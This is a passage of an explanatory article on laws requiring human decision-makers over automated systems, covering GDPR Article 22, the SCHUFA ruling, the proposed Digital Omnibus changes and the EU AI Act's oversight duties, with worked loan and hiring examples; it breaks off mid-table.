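# Legal mandates for human decision-makers and the rubber-stamping problem

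## What the laws ask for and what rubber-stamping means

A legal mandate for a human decision-maker requires a person to make, check or be able to reverse a decision that software would otherwise make alone. These mandates now cover decisions about credit, jobs, welfare benefits and criminal sentences. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which took effect in 2018. Rubber-stamping means that the person routinely approves the software's output without making their own assessment, which can leave the mandate with no practical effect.

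Suppose a bank's software turns an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a credit score of 540, and the bank refuses anyone below 600. A clerk sees only the score and signs the refusal letter. The clerk was technically free not to sign, but had no way to notice if the software had mixed up the applicant with a namesake who never pays. It is hard to say who made the decision, or what the clerk contributed to it beyond a signature.

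### Scores, recommendations and automated decisions

A score is a number that software computes about a person, such as an estimated chance of default. A recommendation proposes an action based on the score, such as refusing an application, investigating the person or releasing them on bail. A decision is automated when the action takes effect without anyone intervening. In *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a bank awarding a loan online.

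In practice, it can be hard to tell which step counts as the decision. The ICO's 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making), defines a decision as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what somebody does or engage a person's rights. Under the guidance, software that only applies a rule set by a human makes no separate decision. The bank's cut-off of 600 is therefore probably just a rule, but the score itself evaluates the applicant, so it could count as a decision before the clerk sees it.

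An output labelled "advice" may still fall under rules on automated decisions. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave argued in *Minding the machine* (2000) that an earlier European rule could cover such an output if the organisation was likely to act on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It says that a process is in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The EDPS presents this as a practical observation, not a legal interpretation.

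No decision is purely a machine's, since people write the programs and choose the data. For this reason, the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq suggests in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the dispute is about when a person takes part. On that view, a workable definition of a solely automated decision is one that an organisation reaches with no human involvement that could have changed it.

### Three forms of mandate

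The most direct legal mandate is a ban on deciding without a person. GDPR Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, subject to exceptions. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) explains that the article has operated as a prohibition in principle since a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. American courts have come close to the same idea. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, so a judge has to remain involved.

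In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, which examines border searches, content moderation and self-driving cars, Wagner (2019) points out that rules for purely automated decisions stop applying once a human takes part, however little that human does. A bank can therefore get around a ban on such decisions by hiring a clerk to approve them.

Legislators can instead require organisations to staff and equip human oversight. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does this for high-risk systems, which are AI systems used for purposes the Act lists as serious, such as hiring, credit or policing. Overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority (*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, 2024). Because this duty applies to the system and the organisation running it, it is harder to satisfy with just a signature. But an organisation could train its overseers well and still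 have nobody reconsider a particular refusal.

The remaining form is a right to have a person review a decision after software has made it. Where the GDPR permits a solely automated decision because it is necessary for a contract or the person affected consented, Article 22(3) gives that person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

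These mandates differ in when a person checks the decision. Prior review happens before the decision takes effect, while review on request happens afterwards, if the affected person asks for it. A ban on solely automated decisions pushes organisations towards prior review, a right to a second look provides review on request, and a staffing duty can support either.

The timing of human review determines who has to deal with a mistake. If a person properly reviews the software's output before it takes effect, an applicant wrongly marked for refusal simply gets the loan. If review happens only on request, she goes without the loan, and has to find out that software was involved and then object. The EDPS warns that people may not know that an automated system has judged them. Even a successful objection could achieve little. In Bygrave's reading, the 1995 European rule then required the organisation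 only to review its criteria critically. The EDPS therefore treats the moment before an output takes effect as the most important one for oversight. Similarly, under the ICO's draft guidance, human involvement is real only if the reviewer acts while the outcome can still change, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*.

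Review on request does have advantages. The person objecting brings facts that the software never had, and the reviewer sees a small number of disputed cases, where mistakes are probably more common, instead of a long series of mostly correct decisions.

Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, sorts mandates by the overseer's job rather than by their legal wording. The overseer can be a final decision-maker, a system operator, or a "supply chain input". The distinction matters because each job gives the overseer a different relationship to the organisation that controls the automation, and spreads blame differently.

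### Where the rules came from

The rule is older than the technology it now governs, dating back to France's data protection law of 1978. That law followed a scandal in the 1970s, when a news report revealed that the French government planned a database, SAFARI, that would link everything the state held on each citizen through a single identifier. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces how a clause on automated decisions got into the law. The government's 1976 bill covered only courts and public administration, but the final Article 2 also covered private bodies. It barred courts from basing any assessment of human conduct on automated processing that profiled the person, even as one input among several. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision.

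The parliamentary report behind the law shows that its drafters, who had been reading about "crime coefficients" in the United States, feared that decisions would lose their "humane character", though they conceded that human decisions are fallible too. They also feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". They saw these as problems for the distant future and were more immediately worried about databases.

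Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended a softer version of the idea to every member state. It gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated things like their creditworthiness or performance at work. It also allowed exceptions, for instance for contracts, where the organisation either granted the person's request or provided safeguards such as a chance to put their point of view. The European Commission gave an early description of the rubber-stamping problem when it explained its 1992 draft. It warned that a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. Yet the rule applied only to decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a decision could fall outside it if an official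 was involved, even one who deferred to the machine.

Neither the French clause nor the national laws under the Directive had much effect in practice. Huq found only one German decision that seemed to touch on the right. When the EU replaced the Directive, the European Parliament proposed a stricter rule. Its 2014 version, which Djeffal reprints, would have barred significant profiling measures based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and would have required a human assessment with an explanation. The compromise that became the GDPR dropped "predominantly". If the word had stayed, the bank could hardly have avoided the ban by using a clerk who sees only a score.

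### Reasons for and against a human decision

Legislators and scholars have given four main reasons for wanting a person involved in decisions. The most abstract is dignity. Bygrave describes a fear that a person's "data shadow", the image of them held in databases, will displace the actual person, and suggests that being judged by a machine may be an insult in itself. Another reason is error correction. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

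Discretion matters where a rule fits a case badly and someone has to judge whether to depart from it. Accountability, the concern raised in 1977, requires someone to answer for the outcome. These reasons for involving a human require different things of the official. A hearing might respect an applicant's dignity even if the official changes nothing, but error correction has value only if the official changes the decision in the right cases. The weakest form of accountability requires only an official's name on the decision letter. *Humans in the Loop*, Clark's summary of a 2023 article by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists the cynical possibility that the human is there to absorb blame, as a "liability sponge".

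Huq's article is the main sceptical reply. It concludes that none of four considerations justifies a general right to a human decision: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and effects on society at large. Huq agrees that many government systems are badly flawed but sees no reason to assume that people are more accurate. In 2018, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes, and the human choices that replaced it had a far lower hit rate. Software may even protect dignity better in some cases, since welfare claimants, who face stigma, might find it less humiliating than dealing with an official. Huq grants that human discretion keeps the law open to revision, but thinks a political system can provide that flexibility elsewhere. Individuals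 invoking a right one by one are also unlikely to correct the imbalance of power between themselves and institutions.

Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that does not rely on flawed training data, meets industry standards of performance, and respects due process, privacy and equality. Huq limits the proposal to state action and excludes decisions with an ethical component and those where there is nothing well-defined to predict.

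This is a strong argument against the claim that a person always decides better, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that someone should be able to correct a particular mistake. A well-calibrated background check would still wrongly flag a few people, and Taylor would still need someone to check the result.

More recent critics object more strongly to the present rules but still see a role for people. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on every ground, from accuracy to dignity, but calls for human involvement before, after and above the individual decision. Goldenfein reads the empirical studies as consistently finding that human oversight does not improve how systems perform, but also criticises researchers for generalising from highly stylised experiments. Both are criticising the kind of reviewer the law usually provides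 for, so the force of their criticism depends a good deal on what that reviewer was able to do.

### Five conditions of real review

Bygrave described rubber-stamping in 2000. A person formally makes the decision, but it originates in automated processing and nobody actively assesses it before it becomes official. Wagner calls this "quasi-automation" and lists seven signs of it. Under the EU data protection authorities' test, oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority (AEPD), reproduces this test.

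These lists overlap heavily, and five conditions cover most of what they share: information, competence, time, authority, and willingness to disagree. Meaningful human involvement needs all five, because a reviewer who lacks any of the first four cannot reach a different result for good reasons, and a reviewer who is unwilling to disagree will not reach one even with the other four.

The clerk at the bank lacks the information needed to assess the refusal. A reviewer needs the file behind the score and some idea of how the software used it to produce the score. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes plain-language summaries of the reasoning for each decision under review and a display of the system's confidence level.

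Competence means knowing both the field and how the system goes wrong. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence between partners. According to the EDPS, many lacked the training to interpret its scores and did not know how much weight to give them.

Time is the condition organisations are most tempted to cut, because they usually buy automation for its speed. Wagner cites a figure from the EU's border agency that guards have on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The figure is for the whole encounter rather than for reviewing a software alert, but guards are unlikely to have much longer for that. The EDPS checklist suggests a maximum workload for each shift.

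Human overseers must be able to use their formal authority in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could formally change the category. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), some local managers discouraged or forbade such changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors, and heavy workloads and poor training also discouraged them. The EDPS checklist therefore calls for task descriptions to state explicitly that operators may override the system, and for operators to be able to halt it without reprisal.

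People who are able to override a system may still be unwilling to, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume and many staff processed them without proper review. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, whose 2024 work the EDPS draws on, say an overseer needs "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer has to want to reduce the risk to the people affected.

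An outsider might judge willingness by how often reviewers change decisions. Wagner proposes that they should do so regularly, and treats very rare disagreement as a likely sign that they lack real agency. This is a reasonable warning sign but not a definition, because a careful reviewer of a very good system will also agree nearly every time. Suppose software handles 1,000 loan applications and gets 20 wrong. One reviewer finds those 20 and corrects them. Another changes 20 files picked at random, which on average fixes fewer than one error and spoils more than 19 sound decisions. Both reviewers change 2% of all outputs (the override rate), but the first changes 100% of the wrong outputs (the error-detection rate) and the second changes about 2% of them.

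## When a decision counts as automated under GDPR Article 22

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on whether a significant decision about a person was "based solely on automated processing", not on how many errors a reviewer catches. If it was, the organisation needs a specific legal ground for deciding that way and must give the person certain safeguards. Otherwise, the person has no right under the article to ask for a human. The person's protection therefore depends on how little a clerk can do and still count as having taken part.

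### Conditions, exceptions and safeguards

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under the judgment, reprinted in Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, paragraph 1 applies only when three conditions are met: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing (which includes profiling), and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

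The GDPR does not define "decision", but the term has a wide meaning. Recital 71, part of the law's explanatory preamble, extends it to "a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, takes it to cover any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. It reasons that a narrower definition could leave people unprotected when a computer seriously affects them, merely because the step did not look like a formal decision.

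Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their finances, reliability or performance at work. Whether a selection counts as profiling depends more on its purpose than on the technique. The Dutch regulator gives the example of software that selects everyone above a certain amount. This is profiling if the reason is that people above that amount tend to carry some risk, but if the reason is that a different statutory rate applies to them, the software is only applying the law to a fact.

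The condition about effects is the main limit on the article's scope. A tax assessment, a fine or a permit changes someone's legal position and always qualifies. Other effects must be judged case by case. The Dutch regulator, drawing on guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, looks for decisions that could considerably affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, that have lasting effects, or that lead to exclusion or discrimination. The test is what effects that kind of decision could have, so an organisation cannot avoid the article by showing that a particular applicant was not harmed. Favourable decisions can also qualify.

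A decision that meets all the conditions is unlawful unless one of the exceptions in paragraph 2 applies: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Because the Court treats the article as a prohibition, a bank can break it even if no applicant has objected.

Paragraph 3 gives people the right to human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the decision, but only where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent. The Court largely removed that limit by holding that a law authorising automated decisions must grant the same rights, and must also require sound statistical methods and measures to limit errors and discrimination. Under every exception, then, the person can get a human to look at the decision afterwards. Paragraph 4 adds stricter limits for sensitive data such as health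 or ethnic origin.

The organisation must also tell people that it makes decisions automatically, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. People can ask for the same information later under Article 15, which gives them a general right of access to their own data.

### The incentive to add a person

These duties are expensive, and an organisation can avoid all of them if its decisions are not "solely" automated. Suppose one bank lets its software send refusals directly. It needs an exception, and it must tell applicants about the software's logic and keep staff available for those who ask for a person. A second bank runs the same software but has a clerk sign each letter. If the signature is enough, the second bank has only the GDPR's general duties, such as having a lawful basis for using the data and keeping the data accurate. According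 to Noguera, before the SCHUFA ruling companies generally believed that a human final step kept them outside the article even when they relied heavily on a score.

An applicant at the second bank may, perversely, get less human attention than if the bank had never hired the clerk. Article 22 lets her insist that a person examine her case at the first bank, but not at the second, where a person has supposedly examined it already.

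The data protection authorities anticipated this problem in their guidelines on automated decisions (WP251), which they drafted in October 2017 and finalised in February 2018, before the GDPR applied. Under WP251, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The "token gesture" test comes from the same guidelines. The authorities also expect organisations to record in their impact assessments how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

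The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that the official must understand how the selection rule or algorithm works and how it affects the final decision. It expanded on this requirement in separate guidance in 2025. The organisation must also be able to explain this if necessary, so that the person affected can defend herself in court.

This answer is sensible but hard to enforce. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the outcome depends on how the clerk reviewed the application, which the applicant cannot see. The refusal letter will look the same whether the clerk spent half an hour on the file or two seconds, and any records of the review will be with the bank.

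### The SCHUFA case

The Court of Justice focused on the credit score rather than the clerk who uses it. SCHUFA, a private company, supplies lenders and other businesses with information on consumers' creditworthiness. It estimates the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan, assuming that people with similar characteristics behave alike.

A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to reveal which factors it used and how much weight it gave each. It also said it only informed its business partners, who made the decisions.

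OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who in June 2020 declined to order SCHUFA to do more. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred two questions to the Court of Justice. The main one was whether an agency's calculation of a score is itself a solely automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If the answer was no, the second question was whether Germany could keep its own extra conditions for the use of scores.

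The Court answered yes to the main question, so it did not address the other. It found the concept of a decision broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question described it as automated. To assess the effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" where the score is too low. A score with such a determining role significantly affects the applicant, regardless of who signs the refusal.

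The Court also saw a risk that, with three parties involved, organisations could circumvent Article 22 and leave a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency, SCHUFA, would then need no exception and owe no safeguards. OQ could not demand information from SCHUFA about the logic behind the score, because SCHUFA would not be making a decision. She might be able to demand it from the bank, but a bank generally does not know how the agency built the score.

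Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception covers it. The Wiesbaden court thought the only German provision that could provide one was Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which requires, among other things, that scores rest on a scientifically recognised statistical method and not on address data alone. The court doubted that Paragraph 31 was sufficient, because it regulates the use of scores but not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges, but warned that if Paragraph 31 was not sufficient, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of the prohibition.

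Noguera expects the ruling to reach other sectors that rely heavily on automated outputs, such as insurance, housing and employment. The ruling certainly makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the decision, at least where the score comes from outside, because the bank employee's signature doesn't change the legal status of the agency's score.

### Questions the ruling left open

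The Court did not define "strongly", a word it took from the question referred to it. The only measure in the judgment is the finding about almost all cases. Suppose three lenders buy scores from the same agency, and of every 100 applicants with a low score, one refuses 98, another 80 and the third 50. The first case is close to the facts in SCHUFA, the second is unclear, and the third is probably different enough that the score is not a decision under Article 22. The agency calculates the score in the same way for all three, but whether it has made a decision depends on how often each lender refuses applicants with low scores, which the agency may not know.

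A refusal rate is a poor guide to how a lender uses a score, for the same reason that an override rate is a poor guide to a reviewer's quality. Staff who investigate every low-scoring application and agree with an accurate score 98 times out of 100 produce the same figure as staff who investigate nothing. The Court's phrase "determining role" suggests that the score must cause the refusals, not merely coincide with them. But the judges took the German court's findings as given and did not need to distinguish causation from coincidence.

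It is also unclear who must provide the human intervention. Normally the organisation that makes the automated decision must, which after SCHUFA points to the credit agency. An agency employee could check whether OQ's file contained someone else's debts and correct the score, but could not grant the loan. A bank employee could grant it, but the bank may not have made a solely automated decision of its own. An applicant could therefore have a right to human intervention only from the agency, and would then have to return to the bank with a better score.

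The Court also did not rule on the bank's own refusal. It mentioned only in passing, with the words "even assuming", that the article might cover the refusal too. It is also uncertain whether the article covers scores that a bank calculates itself. The broad meaning of "decision" seems to include them, but the argument about the gap is much weaker because a bank that built the score can also explain it. For these scores, the main test is probably still the one in WP251, which concerns the clerk's actual influence.

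*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, dealt with the kind of explanation that OQ had failed to get. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from her personal data to the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

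For someone in OQ's position, this may be more useful than the right to a human reviewer. If the agency tells her that she would have passed with €8,000 less debt, and she has no debts, she knows the file is wrong and can say so. A reviewer who hears only that she disagrees with the refusal has much less information to work with.

In *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring*, Westphal (2025) reported in November that the Court would examine how far Article 22 extends to online retailers that use automated risk scores. The case comes from a dispute between an Austrian consumer group and a retailer, and could affect which payment options shops offer. Much may depend on whether the Court considers losing the option to pay by invoice a significant effect, since it matters less than losing a loan.

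### Decisions made in several stages

SCHUFA concerned two steps, a score and a refusal. Many processes have more, and software often determines which cases a person sees at all. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) describe five complications that arise when automated and manual stages follow each other.

A process can involve plenty of human judgement overall and still be fully automated for some people. If an employer's software rejects 900 of 1,000 job applications and managers carefully interview the other 100, no person has assessed the 900. Automation at an early stage can also rule out later outcomes, as when a manager may choose freely but only from a shortlist. In such a chain, it may be hard to tell which step is "the decision", and whether its significance depends on what could happen to a person or on what did happen. Binns and Veale also warned that attention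 to the final step distracts from the earlier ones. They doubted that courts or regulators could find readings of Article 22 that were clear, fair and consistent across many realistic cases. Two years later, the SCHUFA ruling partly settled which step counts as the decision, at least for credit scores.

The Dutch government faced the same difficulty with taxes. Its tax service uses software to select some returns for a manual check and settles the rest automatically. In April 2024 the state secretary responsible asked the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether this required new legislation. The regulator answered in October with a general analysis and did not investigate how the software worked in practice.

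If the software goes through 100,000 returns and selects 1,000, then in the regulator's analysis it has profiled all 100,000, because the rest were profiled as low risk. It has also decided whether or not to select each return, though the two outcomes have different effects.

For the 99,000, not being selected has no significant effect in itself. The tax assessment that follows does have a legal effect and is made without human involvement, but the regulator regards setting the amount as a separate decision, unconnected in substance with the risk profile. This distinction matters because Dutch law exempts public bodies from the ban on automated decisions unless the decision is based on profiling. The regulator thinks the exemption is defective because it leaves the necessary safeguards to each public body, but that general administrative law provides them in this case. The tax service must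 still disclose in the assessment that it used automated risk selection.

An official checks each of the 1,000 selected returns before setting the tax. If the check is meaningful, the assessment is not solely automated and Article 22 does not in principle apply to it. The selection itself may still fall under Article 22 if its effects are significant. The regulator does not count the time and effort of a light, ordinary check as significant, or the greater chance of finding an error in the taxpayer's favour. It takes a different view of effects that recur, last a long time or carry over into other settings. If the tax service automatically stored the label "high risk" or shared it for other uses, without meaningful human involvement, the effect would readily count as significant and the storing or sharing would need its own legal basis.

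The Dutch regulator's treatment of the 99,000 looks a little convenient, because it separates the risk profile from the assessment that follows, whereas the Court of Justice refused to treat a credit score as a mere preparatory step. The two positions are compatible if the test is whether the earlier output determines the later result. A low credit score nearly always leads to a refusal. A low-risk profile means that nobody will check the return, but the amount of tax still depends on what the taxpayer declared and on the tax rules. The distinction would no longer hold if the software also used the profile to adjust the amount.

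The regulator also takes the unusual view that human intervention comes after the automated decision and before its consequences. On this view, the software's selection remains a decision however well the official does the job, but the official's work prevents it from having significant effects. This fits SCHUFA rather well, since the Court also treated the output as a decision and then asked what it led to.

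### One loan application under four arrangements

The earlier example makes the rules easier to compare. Because of a mix-up with a namesake, the applicant scored 540 at a bank that requires 600.

In the simplest arrangement, the bank calculates the score itself and its system sends the refusal. This falls under Article 22 and almost exactly matches the example in recital 71. The bank must rely on an exception, most likely contract or explicit consent. If the applicant asks, it must also have a person intervene, who may then discover the namesake.

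If the bank adds a clerk who sees only the score and signs the letter, the refusal is still solely automated under the WP251 guidelines, because the clerk has no actual influence on the result. The bank therefore has the same duties to the applicant as before. But it will probably tell her that an employee made the decision, and she will have to find out what the employee did. The Court of Justice did not rule on this arrangement in SCHUFA, so this conclusion rests mainly on WP251.

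Now suppose the bank buys the score from an agency. The bank's clerk also has the application form, but she refuses nearly everyone who scores below 600. The agency's score is itself a decision under Article 22, even though a clerk handles the application, so the agency needs an exception and must be able to explain the score. The bank's refusal probably falls under the article too if the clerk never departs from the score. If she occasionally looks at the rest of the file and lends to someone with 580, the bank can argue that its own decision falls outside the article.

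The last clerk opens the file behind the score, notices debts at an address where the applicant has never lived, and has the authority to approve the loan. Her decision falls outside Article 22 whether she approves or refuses it. The agency's score may still count as a decision under the article, depending on how her colleagues work. If they all work as she does, the bank no longer draws strongly on the score, and the agency has probably made no such decision. If the rest of the office follows the score, the agency's scores for that bank are likely to remain decisions.

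An applicant whom a careful clerk refuses by mistake has no right under Article 22 to another human review, because the law treats the clerk's review as sufficient. That is reasonable if the clerk really considered the application. Banks therefore have another reason to describe their clerks as careful.

### The proposal to rewrite the article

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. Paragraph 1 currently opens with a person's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, it would instead state that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only under one of the existing exceptions. The exception for contracts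 would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

The change of tone drew attention because a right would become a conditional permission. On paper, the set of permitted decisions would stay nearly the same, because the word "only" limits them to the listed exceptions. The addition about contracts matters more in practice. WP251 reads "necessary" narrowly, so automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work equally well. A bank with enough loan officers might fail that test, but under the Commission's wording it would not matter that the officers could have decided the application themselves.

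The proposal would leave paragraph 3 unchanged, so applicants would keep the right to human intervention. But more organisations could rely on that right instead of having a person review decisions beforehand, so some decisions would be reviewed only if the applicant asks.

The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council, resisted the new structure but came to accept the point about contracts. After the first compromise text of February 2026, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the article's structure. In April the Council's presidency, then held by Cyprus, circulated a new version, which the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains. At the request of several governments, this version also kept the prohibition and still framed it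 as a right. It took the point about contracts from the Commission's proposal and put it in recital 38. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also notes that the recital restates the individual's right.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate dated 22 June, took the same approach. Article 22 would keep the form critics wanted, beginning with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, followed by the exceptions. The draft would also keep much of the substance the Commission wanted. Recital 38 would make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could also make it. Where several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive.

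The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (Council of the European Union, 2026), presents the position as a simplification of data, privacy and cyber reporting rules. Article 22 was not the main story in the press, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, leads with the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The two institutions can begin negotiating a final text with the Commission only after that. If the final text keeps the Council's June wording on contracts, banks will find it easier to justify automatic refusals.

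Until then, the current Article 22 applies, as the Court has interpreted it. Both the Commission's proposal and the June draft would keep the word "solely", so a bank would still have the same reason to get a clerk to sign the letter.

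## The EU AI Act's duty to make systems overseeable and to staff the oversight

If a clerk signs a bank's refusal letters, the refusals may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the EU's AI Act still covers the bank's software. The Act classifies a system by its purpose. A system is normally high-risk if its provider, the body that develops it and puts it on the market, intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. Safety-related AI in products such as medical devices can be high-risk too. In draft guidelines of May 2026, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the European Commission stated that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The law firm Arthur Cox explains that involving a person doesn't change the system's purpose or the area in which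 an organisation uses it.

The AI Act requires that people can supervise the system as it runs, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether anyone took part in a particular decision. The employer whose software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants unread could in principle meet the Act's oversight duty if competent staff monitored the system and could step in, but it would still need an exception under Article 22 for those rejections. Even when a person signs off each rejection, complying with the AI Act does not settle whether the decision satisfies Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that such a decision can still be solely automated, because in SCHUFA the Court of Justice looked at what determined the outcome and not just at who was formally responsible.

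### What the provider has to build

The official text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use, including through a suitable interface. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It must also cover misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, which arguably includes an office using an advisory ranking as an automatic cut-off.

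Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a screen that shows the CV beside the score. It can also identify measures for the organisation using the system (the deployer) to carry out, such as having two recruiters check each shortlist.

Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly. For software that ranks CVs, this could mean knowing that it has trouble with foreign qualifications and having a display that shows sudden jumps in the rejection rate. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, so a recruiter needs to know whether a score of 72 is a probability, a percentile or a number of points.

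Overseers must also be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. In hiring, a safe state would presumably mean leaving pending applications for a person to review instead of rejecting them.

One unusual item on the list requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on an output automatically. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU rule that names a cognitive bias. The phrase was already in the Commission's 2021 draft, and they found little in the legislative history to explain it.

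Article 14 requires all of these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers considerable discretion. It mainly covers information and the technical side of authority, out of the five conditions of real review. It does not mention time, and for most systems it does not require an overseer to look at any particular decision.

### Two people for a biometric match

The exception is remote biometric identification, where software identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

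How much the additional reviewer helps depends on how "separately" the two reviewers judge each match. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about 4. If the same 20 lookalikes fool both, or if one reviewer sees the other's verdict and goes along with it, the additional reviewer adds almost nothing.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act therefore allows governments to drop its most demanding check in settings where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. Article 26 covers part of the gap by barring police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on" the output of a system that identifies people from recordings. But that wording raises the same question as Article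 22 of the GDPR about whether token human involvement is enough.

### What the deployer has to do

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, but it is free to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures. "Support" could well include enough time, but this is not explicit in the text.

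Deployers can easily comply with the duty to staff oversight on paper only. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who holds the job, but not whether that person can understand the system's outputs or has ever changed one.

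Suppose a software company sells a system that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose 20 of 400 people for interview. The Act would divide the duties between them roughly as follows.

| Who | Duty under the Act | What it could mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Software company (provider) | Design a system that people can oversee (Article 14) | Recruiters can open the CV behind each rank and change the rank. The instructions warn that the system underrates people with career breaks. |
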